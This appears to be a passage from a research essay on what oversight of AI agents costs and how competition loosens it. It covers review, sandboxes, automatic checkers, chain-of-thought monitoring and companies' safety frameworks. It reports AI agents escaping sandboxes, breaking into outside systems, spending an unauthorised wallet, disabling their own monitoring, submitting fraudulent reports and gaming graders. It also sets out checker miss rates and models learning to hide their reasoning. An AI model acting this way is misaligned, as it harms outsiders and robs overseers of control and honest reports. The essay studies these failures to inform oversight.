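For every 100 changes at the start, there were 310 by the end. The number that reviewers commented on rose from 39 to about 65, and they approved most of the additional changes without comment. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, so the company got more written reviews mainly by adding reviewers.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much output the company would have lost under the old standard. If it had insisted on comments for 39% of changes, and its reviewers had commented on no more changes than they did, it could have handled about 167 changes instead of 310, or 46% fewer. The true loss would probably have been smaller, because reviewers who had to comment would have found some extra time. The number of changes is also a poor measure of how much the software improved.

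The company seems to have lost little by checking less. Developers later reversed about the same share of changes as before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss defects, outages and code that will be hard to maintain. A firm that looks only at reversals could conclude that review was a waste of time, then discover these problems two years later.

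AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval than other changes of the same size by the same author in the same month, although they needed no more rounds of revision.

This study is unusually good evidence that control lowers output, which is the first step of the claim about competition. It is weaker evidence for the third step, because the pressure came from an internal target and the study does not show a rival taking the company's customers. The company also had unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects, where the gains were largest, so most firms would probably lose less output under similar controls.

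### How much review limits finished software

The number of finished software releases may grow much less than the number of proposed changes. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, saved 180% more sets of code changes and worked on 50% more projects, but released only 30% more finished versions.

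Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by weak links. Software passes through several stages, and people still do much of the work in the later ones, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. They estimate it at 0.25, which is low. A simplified version with a single stage and equal weights is

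Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Suppose the amount of code that AI helps to write, the human effort that goes into checking and releasing it, and the amount of finished software all start at 1. If the code rises to 2.8 and human effort stays the same, finished software rises only to 1.24. Even unlimited code would raise it only to 1.26. If the code rises to 2.8 and human effort also becomes twice as productive, finished software reaches 2.27.

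Under these assumptions, a firm that already has plenty of AI-written code gains almost nothing from more of it and a great deal from speeding up human review. This gives firms a strong incentive to weaken review, and that incentive grows as AI gets better at writing code.

The study does not separate review from the other human stages, however. Those include deciding what to build and when to release it, and a firm that dropped every review would still have those bottlenecks. Customer demand may be another. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in three of four large marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of them. A company that dropped review to release more software might therefore find little demand for it.

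### Whether a human reviewer improves the result

The full cost of review depends on whether the reviewer prevents expensive mistakes or makes the result worse. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came mostly in tasks that involved making a decision. When the AI was more accurate than the person, adding the person tended to lower accuracy.

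Those experiments date from 2020 to 2023, before today's agents, and mostly measured average accuracy. An owner may keep a reviewer to guard against one disastrous error in ten thousand actions, and an error that rare would barely change average accuracy.

More recent studies compare human and AI reviewers of scientific papers, who also look for faults in someone else's work. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. When an AI raised a point that no human had raised, the point was correct 82% of the time. A panel of three AI reviewers commented on 83% of the parts of a paper that a human panel commented on, but made only 46% of the human panel's specific criticisms. Pairs of AI reviewers made the same criticism about 21% of the time, compared with 3% for pairs of humans.

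The artificial intelligence conference AAAI tried AI reviews on its submissions. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that 54% of survey respondents found the reviews useful and 49% thought the AI had missed points a human would probably have caught.

Adding an AI reviewer to a human one therefore seems worthwhile. Replacing people with several copies of the same AI seems worse, because the copies tend to notice the same things. The software company did some of each: automated review covered most of its changes, and nearly a third of them no longer had a human reviewer. Neither study measured rare, serious errors in code, so neither shows how much protection an owner loses by removing the human reviewer.

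### How a sandbox can save money

Some restrictions reduce the delay that supervision causes. A sandbox is a closed environment that limits which files an agent can change and which computers it can contact. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) says that constantly clicking "approve" slows development, and offers a sandbox as the alternative. The agent can run commands inside the sandbox without asking, because a mistake cannot affect anything outside. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that this reduced permission requests by 84%. Users had approved about 93% of requests, so most of the eliminated interruptions had probably added little safety.

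OpenAI's figures for Codex show a similar saving. In the company's illustrative count, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that even the automatic reviewer does not check routine actions that the sandbox already permits. The sandbox alone therefore made approval unnecessary for about 93% of actions.

The remaining 720 requests still take two hours of a person's time if each takes ten seconds to approve. If each waits two minutes because the person is busy, the agent is idle for a total of 24 hours. A waiting agent uses almost no computing power, and its owner can run other agents meanwhile, but the delay is a problem when someone needs the result that afternoon. These durations are invented, since no reliable public figure exists for how long agents wait.

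Someone has to configure a sandbox for each new tool, and work that needs the internet or the rest of the computer may require an exception to its restrictions. Anthropic's coding sandbox blocks network access by default, so an agent couldn't look up documentation or download a library until someone allowed it. In the company's chat app, Claude runs code in a temporary container with no access to the user's own files. This is very safe, but it rules out tasks such as reorganizing those files. Nobody seems to have measured what share of useful work such limits exclude.

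Stronger isolation can also make a product less reliable. Anthropic ran Cowork, its agent for office workers, in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. At first the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so the product was unusable if the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent's decision-making outside and kept only code execution inside, a change it says had little effect on security.

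Containing Claude made it harder to monitor. Customers' security teams also complained that the barrier isolating Claude blocked their monitoring software, so they couldn't watch what the agent was doing as it happened. Administrators can now collect logs afterward, but Anthropic admits this is not the same as live monitoring.

Anthropic concludes that, in general, a tight boundary allows looser supervision. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly predicted that approval of every action would disappear but limits on access would survive. If firms can replace an expensive control with a cheaper one that protects about as well, competition should lead them to do so. In that case, fewer approvals would not mean that the agent is less safe.

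### What automatic checkers cost

An automatic checker uses computing power and sometimes blocks harmless actions. The one in Claude Code has two stages. The first quickly decides whether to allow an action and leans toward blocking. If the first stage would block the action, the second reasons about it before deciding. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports tests on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and 1,000 invented attempts to leak data.

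| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Unwanted actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempted leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

For every 1,000 harmless actions, the first stage alone would raise 85 false alarms and the full system 4. A false alarm usually leads to one retry, because the checker returns its reason for refusing the action and the agent tries another approach. The agent stops for human input only after three refusals in a row or twenty in total.

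The second stage removed 95% of false alarms but let through more than twice as many dangerous actions. With only 52 examples, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic says the system is a big improvement for people who had switched off approvals and arguably a step backward for those who had checked each action carefully. Competition could loosen control in the same way if developers kept their checkers but made them interrupt a little less each time customers complained.

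OpenAI's reviewer also rarely interrupts work. OpenAI reports that it approved 99.1% of the requests that reached it in a sample of the company's own work from March 2026. At that rate it would refuse six or seven of every 10,000 agent actions, and some of those refusals were presumably right. The rate may not be comparable with Anthropic's, because the two companies' agents do different work and send different actions to the checker. Both sets of figures also come from use by employees of AI companies, who may give agents clearer instructions than most customers do.

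Anthropic does not give a running cost for its agent checker, but the design keeps it low. The second stage runs only on what the first flags and can reuse nearly all of the first stage's computation on the same text.

Better figures exist for chatbots. In 2025 Anthropic published tests of Constitutional Classifiers, filters that check conversations for dangerous help, such as instructions for making chemical weapons. The filters added about 24% to the computing needed to run the model and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. A redesigned version, which the company described in early 2026, added about 1% and refused about 0.05%.

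The developers studied by He and colleagues were each using $856 worth of Claude Code a month by April 2026. A checker that added 24% would cost another $205, and one that added 1% would cost less than $9. If an engineer costs $100 an hour, about five minutes spent approving requests would cost as much as the 1% checker does in a month. Firms would save very little by switching that checker off.

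Defenses against malicious instructions hidden in emails and web pages can reduce an agent's output more, because they interfere with how the agent plans. Some kinds of defensive training made small agents fail at most of their tasks. CaMeL, an approach that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, restricts the system around the model instead. One model writes the plan after seeing only the user's request, so nothing in an email can change it. A second model reads the email but cannot use any tools. On a standard set of office, banking and travel tasks, agents completed 77% with this protection and 84% without it.

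A loss of 7 percentage points may be well worth it for a bank but unacceptable for a company whose agent only sorts newsletters. Some of the failures occur because the design works poorly when the right plan depends on the email's contents. Researchers have also tested wider control protocols that combine several kinds of checks, and they generally find that increasing safety somewhat reduces usefulness.

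### Visible reasoning as cheap oversight

Many models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they act. Developers already pay for this text because it improves the answer, so monitoring it adds little more than the cost of reading it. The monitor is usually another AI model that checks for signs that the agent has misunderstood its instructions or intends to break them. Ozer and Nti's cheating agents, for example, nearly always mentioned in their reasoning a problem that they usually left out of their reports.

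Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, write that such a monitor needs text that is legible, meaning that a person can follow it, and that covers all the steps needed to reach the answer. Leading models did well on both in late 2025, but a joint paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), warned that this form of oversight was fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

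OpenAI researchers have used the term "monitorability tax" for what developers give up to keep a model's reasoning easy to monitor, and in 2025 they described two forms of it. A developer can avoid training a model to make its reasoning look good, because that training can make the reasoning less honest, but the developer then loses any improvement the training would have brought. The developer can also use a smaller model that reasons for longer instead of a larger one that reasons briefly. The smaller model may perform equally well and be easier to monitor, but it needs more computing power in total.

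Suppose a task takes the larger model 2,000 tokens at $20 per million, or 4 cents, and the smaller model 12,000 tokens at $5 per million, or 6 cents. The smaller model costs 50% more, so the tax is 50%. Leike measures the alignment tax the same way. OpenAI's researchers did not produce a single percentage for all models and tasks.

The tax is likely to rise as models become able to solve harder problems without writing anything down. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found this growing ability in pre-release tests of companies' models. It measured a problem's difficulty by how long a strong mathematics student would need to solve it. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that without written steps, earlier models could solve problems that would take the student up to about 6 minutes, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve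 problems that would take about 40.

A model that can solve only 6-minute mathematics problems without writing out its reasoning has to write it out for anything harder, so oversight adds almost no expense. Once a model can solve 40-minute problems this way, it may write out its reasoning mainly because its developer requires it. The developer then pays for text that adds less to the answer, and a rival that drops the requirement gets faster and cheaper results. Mathematics problems are a narrow test, though, and an agent that spends days on a project will probably still need written notes.

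Models are also getting better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented models' lack of control as reassuring. By December, the institute had found that recent models could follow instructions to leave something out of their reasoning more often than older ones, though not reliably over very long texts. In the technical report behind those findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that many properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

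Ordinary progress may be enough to make models harder to monitor through their written reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models which predict text better after their initial training can also solve more problems without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase their control over what they write. OpenAI expects monitoring to become harder as it builds more intelligent models. To prevent this, a developer might have to give up some of the improvements that make its products competitive, which would cost far more than reading a model's reasoning.

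Companies already seem to face this choice. Marcus (2026) relays in *Red Alert* a report by the news site The Information that OpenAI was exploring a technique in which models reveal less of their thinking. Marcus is a longtime critic of OpenAI, and the report does not establish how much the company would gain from the technique.

Customers have little influence over whether a model's reasoning stays informative, because they often cannot see it. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of what AI companies offered as of May 2026, OpenAI gave customers only summaries, and Anthropic's most capable models left the reasoning out unless the customer changed a setting. When OpenAI first hid its models' reasoning in 2024, it listed competitive advantage among its reasons. Customers who cannot read the reasoning have no easy way to tell whether it is getting less informative, so they cannot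 reward a developer that keeps it useful.

### Costs by type

Most of the figures below come from software work, and several come from the company that sells the control.

| Cost | Best available figure | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Human review time | Up to 46% fewer code changes if one firm had kept its old standard, estimated from the data of He and colleagues | The value of those changes and of the errors that review would have caught |
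| Delay in human review | About 20% longer for AI-written changes (He and colleagues) | No reliable figure for how long agents wait for approvals |
| Interruptions | 84% fewer with a sandbox (Anthropic) | How much finished output rises as a result |
| Computing power for filters | About 24% for an early chatbot filter, about 1% for a later one | No reliable figure for checkers of agents' actions |
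| Harmless actions blocked | 0.4% (Anthropic); at most 0.9% of requests to leave the sandbox (OpenAI) | Rates among ordinary customers |
| Defense against malicious instructions | 77% of tasks completed instead of 84% with CaMeL | Losses in everyday commercial work |
| Building and maintaining sandboxes | No reliable figure | Staff time, failures and lost visibility |
| Tasks ruled out by restricted access | No reliable figure | The share of useful work that owners give up |
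| Keeping reasoning visible | No reliable general figure | The capability and speed that developers forgo |

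## How much freedom users and operators give AI systems

People who use coding agents can usually choose how closely to supervise them, and many stop approving individual actions as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied Claude Code between late 2025 and early 2026. At that time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for people with about 750 sessions.

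Heavy users may have wanted fewer interruptions from the start. The figures cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out in February averaged about five a day. The default setting may also exaggerate the change, since new users who disliked the prompts first had to find out how to turn them off.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, during about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work between starting and stopping. Anthropic thinks that experienced users had switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something went wrong. But the technology site The Decoder stressed that experienced users don't intervene much more often. They still let about 91% of turns run without interruption.

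Many interruptions had little to do with safety. The most common reason, at 32%, was to give Claude missing information or correct it, and another 17% came from users who found Claude slow or excessive. An interruption also comes after the agent has started work, which is too late if it has already sent an email. In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by customers' agents, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible, though that is still about 8 in every 1,000.

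In the same sample, people were less involved in harder tasks. They had some part in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are probably too high, because the AI that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so people supervise agents least closely on the tasks where agents have the most chances to go wrong.

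Users have also let agents work for longer. The typical turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds throughout the study, but the longest 1 in 1,000 went from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The increase was steady even when Anthropic released a better model, which suggests users had been giving the agent less freedom than it could handle. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

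### Users who turn approvals off

By the summer of 2026, many Claude Code users had turned off its permission prompts or had written rules that made them nearly meaningless. Anthropic reported that 25% of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips all permission prompts. In June, about half of active command-line users had written rules that approved some commands automatically, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules let the agent run any Python program, which allowed it to do almost anything.

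OpenAI found the same habit among its own employees. Trębacz and colleagues write that a sizable minority had allowed every command beginning with the word "python". One configuration file always let Codex launch another copy of itself with the checks turned off.

Employers often want more control than their programmers do. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, whose colleagues hated approving prompts, but their company thought letting them skip all approvals was too dangerous for security and legal reasons. Kai started building an automatic approver before Anthropic released one. He now uses Anthropic's for all his own coding, often running three or four sessions at once, but returns to manual approval when Claude reviews other people's code for him.

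An employer can prevent individual programmers from letting an agent work outside its sandbox. For example, the settings OpenAI has published for its own use of Codex allow only modes that keep the agent inside the sandbox.

Because so many people had already stopped checking, replacing approvals with an automatic check probably tightened control overall. Suppose 100 users each face one dangerous command, 25 of them skip all prompts, and the other 75 catch 13.6% of such commands, as Anthropic's paid testers did. Together they stop about 10 commands. If the 75 switch to the automatic check, which blocked 89% in the same test, it stops about 67, even if the other 25 still skip all prompts. Claude Code's automatic mode also sets aside the broadest rules that users have written.

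Data from real work show the same pattern. Among sessions from May and June that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. These data are harder to interpret because people may choose manual approval for their riskiest work, which would raise the rate of harm in those sessions even if the approvals helped.

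### Rivalry, convenience, fatigue and trust

Users might stop approving actions because competitors are getting ahead, because approving is tedious, because they are too tired to keep paying attention, or because the agent has earned some trust. Only the first reason is competitive pressure, and the other three are much easier to identify in the available data.

A high approval rate is poor evidence of fatigue. Users of Claude Code approved 97% of permission prompts, but most of the commands were probably harmless, so even a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them. Anthropic's experiment is more informative because every tester saw one command that they should have refused. Testers refused it about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of the time when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The agent had done nothing to justify more trust in a plainly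 dangerous command, so fatigue is the more likely explanation for the drop.

Users pay more attention when the question seems worth answering. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for whole tasks. Some of those rejections surely came from users changing their minds about what to build rather than from concern about safety. Even so, people who approve every small command without reading it may still supervise the work by reviewing plans.

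Trust fits the data from Anthropic's own staff, who intervened less as Claude succeeded more. But experience is a good guide only to failures that happen often. Suppose a user has completed n sessions without a disaster. The highest disaster rate, p, that is still reasonably compatible with that record, at 95% confidence, satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 750 sessions without a disaster, the risk of one could still be as high as 1 in 250 per session. At that rate, a company whose 200 programmers each run five sessions a day would expect four disasters a day. No company would tolerate that, so the true rate must be far lower, but one programmer could not learn this from 750 sessions.

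None of these studies recorded what the users' competitors were doing. To detect the effect of rivalry, researchers would need to know whether firms loosen control soon after a competitor does, or whether firms in crowded markets allow more freedom than similar firms with few rivals. They could also compare paid work with hobbies, where nobody loses customers by being slow. In Anthropic's data, the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January 2026. One explanation the company suggests is that people had returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined tasks at work. If so, they had given their agents more freedom on projects where they faced no competition. But the number of users also doubled in those weeks, which could explain the decline by itself.

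Businesses also seem to have been more cautious than individuals. When Anthropic made the automatic check the default for individuals and teams in August, it left the check optional for large companies to give their administrators time to review it. Some companies moved quickly. Garner Health made it the default for all 550 of its employees. But in a 2025 survey of 306 people who build or run agents, Melissa Pan and colleagues found that 68% of the agents in commercial use took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. Reliability was the builders' main concern. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so the figure is probably out of date, but it shows that many firms kept close control when agents made frequent mistakes.

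Rivalry is easier to see among companies that sell coding agents. Anthropic and OpenAI introduced automatic checks within about a month of each other in the spring of 2026. Both said that users were turning off all protection because of constant prompts, and Trębacz and colleagues also mention "large productivity costs". A company whose agent kept stopping would presumably have lost customers to one whose agent didn't, although neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published figures on this.

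The same rivalry gave both companies a reason to make their checks work. Anthropic paid an outside firm to attack both products with instructions hidden in web pages and other material the agents read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models tested with the automatic check, while 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model with the equivalent check. Anthropic advertised this result and stopped charging users on most of its plans for the computing power the check uses. OpenAI had already released a newer version, so the gap may have closed. Attacks like these would harm the customer, who therefore has a reason to pay for protection.

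### What loose operation has cost

The most serious published failures happened inside AI companies during training and testing, rather than in customers' products. In July 2026, several OpenAI models were taking hacking tests without internet access. They got around the restriction and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to look for answers to the test. They also gained control of part of OpenAI's research network.

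OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company ran these tests with fewer safeguards than its products have because it wanted to find out what the models could do. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software that surround a model in ChatGPT could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure during the same tests by a factor of more than 100. It also found that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

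Competition does not obviously explain these gaps. Including the product's instructions might have made the tests less informative, but a monitor that only reads a model's reasoning doesn't affect its performance. OpenAI was already using such monitors on most of its internal coding agents, so it evidently found them affordable. A team had noticed some of the unauthorized behavior in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what that behavior meant, and the tests resumed. Haste could have contributed to both failures, though OpenAI's account doesn't say so.

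OpenAI then tightened control. It paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release, moved staff to security and alignment, and isolated its test environments more strictly. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company also began requiring that its more capable models' reasoning be monitored whenever they use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says the work brought "significant cost and delays to frontier research".

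This is the clearest case of a leading developer giving up speed for control while its rivals kept working. The agents had attacked OpenAI's own network and embarrassed it publicly, so the damage that control would spare the owner (D in the earlier notation) was large. The case therefore doesn't show that OpenAI would do the same to protect outsiders alone.

Some of the other incidents hurt mainly outsiders. In June, an OpenAI model researching health costs got into a statistics website run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports the government's finding that the model opened both public and non-public files. *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (Novaknown, 2026) reports that OpenAI and the government both say there is no evidence that the model reached patients' records. Prime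 Minister Anthony Albanese also said that the model wrote files to a government server, which investigators were still examining in September.

OpenAI didn't find the breach until mid-August, when it reviewed earlier activity because of the Hugging Face incident. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), citing The Guardian, says the company told the Australian government on September 10, 84 days after the breach, in an email to a public inbox. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI*, describes officials as furious about the delay. OpenAI accepted that it should have shared its early findings sooner. The government was also slow. Its agency read the email the next day but didn't ask OpenAI for details until September 22, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that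 show further delays in Canberra.

In September OpenAI began publishing such cases under a new disclosure policy. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the first six. By mid-October the list had reached 19. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most dated from May or June and that OpenAI had discovered or disclosed them months later. One model downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds after a government website had refused it access. Another found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and spent money from it to finish a task. In both cases, the question of whether the action was ethical appeared in the model's written reasoning before the model acted.

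An automated grader did not consistently mark the first model down for this. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suspects that such graders had rewarded successful cheating in earlier training, which would make cheating more common. OpenAI has since blocked models from the live internet during training and testing, improved its grading and extended its monitoring to all of this work, but those steps have not ended the problem. In October one of the company's automated graders tried to submit fraudulent reports. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes agents that weakened internal safety monitoring while working on their tasks.

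Anthropic has had similar failures. In its September 2026 assessment of four incidents, it says that Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. It concluded that the models had dismissed evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to hide what they had done. The operator here mistakenly believed that a control was in place, which is different from choosing to do without one.

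Competition may also have contributed through customers' demand for persistent agents. In his newsletter, thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz discusses an OpenAI model trained to work alone for long periods without giving up. When it reached the limits of its sandbox, it tried to get around them. OpenAI paused internal access to the model, strengthened its safeguards and then restored access under monitoring. Persistence is valuable in an agent that has to finish a long job overnight, so competition can make agents harder to contain even if no company removes any restrictions.

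Nobody knows how common these failures are. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalog kept by a group that evaluates AI systems, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overstepping and deception. The catalog does not include the number of tasks agents completed without trouble. A company that looks for incidents and publishes them will also appear worse than one that does neither.

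Secrecy makes it even harder for victims to trace harm to an AI company. Outsiders mostly learned of these cases because OpenAI chose to disclose them. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that American transparency laws passed so far "wouldn't actually cover these events". Until laws do cover them, a developer can make loose control less damaging to itself by not looking very hard for the harm that results.

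### Cars, prescriptions and airliners

In some industries, a company that wants to save money by removing a human supervisor must first persuade a regulator, which gets none of the savings. Three recent cases differ in how much evidence the regulator wanted and when.

Utah allowed an AI system to start work with very little evidence but limited the harm it could do. In October 2026 the state began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review, in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), reports that the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin. Doctors gradually do less:

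- For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves every prescription before the patient gets it.
- Up to the 500th patient, a doctor reviews each decision afterward.
- After that, a doctor checks a weekly sample.

The formula for a user's good sessions applies here too. If the AI makes no serious mistakes with 100 patients, the true rate of such mistakes could still be as high as 3%. After 500 patients without one, the upper limit falls to 0.6%. A 0.6% rate would be alarming for heart medicine but may be acceptable for acne cream, which seldom does lasting damage. The pilot can detect common errors before the doctors step back, and the short list of treatments limits the damage from rare ones. The company gains by reducing review, but it agreed on the timetable with the state in advance and can't speed it up to compete with a cheaper rival.

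Driverless cars have a much longer record. Waymo analyzed more than 270 million miles that its cars had driven without a human driver through June 2026, and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo did this analysis itself, but the gap is large enough that the cars would still be ahead even if the comparison contained quite serious errors.

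California nevertheless barred the cars from freeways on November 11, 2026. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that several had driven into a freeway construction closure, and that one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. The company's overall crash record is weak evidence of how its cars behave in a situation as unusual as a closed freeway. It is an average over 270 million miles, most of them probably on city streets, because Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in late 2025.

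Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide, which California could not have required. Its cars kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Rivals could have taken some of the freeway business, but Waymo had more to lose from a serious crash. Regulators can take away a driverless car company's right to operate, as they did with Cruise, so the company can lose far more from an accident than the damages it would pay to the victims.

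European regulators have been the most demanding. Long flights carry three or four pilots so that they can take turns resting. Aircraft makers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, which would allow airlines to make many of these flights with two pilots. A study commissioned by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency concluded in 2025 that, with current cockpits, nobody could adequately show this to be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. A pilot flying alone may fall asleep or become ill without anyone noticing, and has no colleague to catch mistakes. The resting pilot needs time to wake up and understand what has gone wrong. The agency has not gone ahead with rules to allow such flights.

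The proposal failed because its supporters had to prove it was safe, rather than its opponents having to prove it was dangerous. Experience could not easily have provided that proof. If airliners have one fatal accident in every 5 million flights, then by the same formula airlines would need about 15 million flights with a lone pilot during cruise, and no fatal accident, to show with 95% confidence that the new arrangement was no worse. Collecting that record would have meant exposing passengers to the risk first, so the agency had to judge from simulators, fatigue studies and an understanding of what the second pilot does.

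## How developers and governments have changed their rules

AI developers write most of their own safety rules, so they can relax them without persuading a regulator. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that lists dangerous abilities a model might gain and the safeguards the company would then add. All three companies have included some allowance in their frameworks for competitors with weaker safeguards.

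### Competitor clauses

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe. The October 2024 version included a less strict condition in a footnote. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's models would then add little to the total risk. Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

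In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that overall risk would not meaningfully increase. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The last condition limits how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards each time, but not how far they can fall in total. If a rival cut its safeguards from 10 to 4 on some scale, OpenAI could cut its own to 5 and still be the more careful of the two. The rival could then cite OpenAI's cut to justify another.

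Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI. It also reported that OpenAI would stop testing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its list of dangers that September, so competition did not force the two companies to make the same choice.

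The Decoder notes that OpenAI's revision came soon after reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews. The shorter reviews are better evidence of pressure than the clause, which has no effect until OpenAI uses it. But OpenAI was also automating more of its testing, so the reviews may have become faster without becoming weaker.

### Anthropic's 2026 revision

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy stated that if a model needed stronger safeguards and the company could not show that they were adequate, "we will restrict model deployment and further scaling". Anthropic removed this rule on February 24, 2026.

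Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, July version) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic also makes a few promises that depend on competitors, most of which concern "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress.

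| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will have one soon | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that it is safe | Match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does |
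| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

The last row is my inference from the other three, and it is the situation in which the race models predict the most danger. The promise in the second row no longer applies if even one competitor is careless. If Anthropic had four competitors and each had an independent 70% chance of making a strong case for safety, the chance that all four would do so is only 24%.

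Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation applies.

Anthropic (2026) said it made the revision partly because its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, so the results did little to persuade other companies or governments to act. It added that politicians had shifted their focus toward competitiveness and economic growth, and that a single company might be unable to meet the requirements for later models. For example, the think tank RAND had called its highest standard for protecting models from theft "currently not possible".

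The company was blunter with reporters. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, it cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. An executive told TIME, according to Semafor, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

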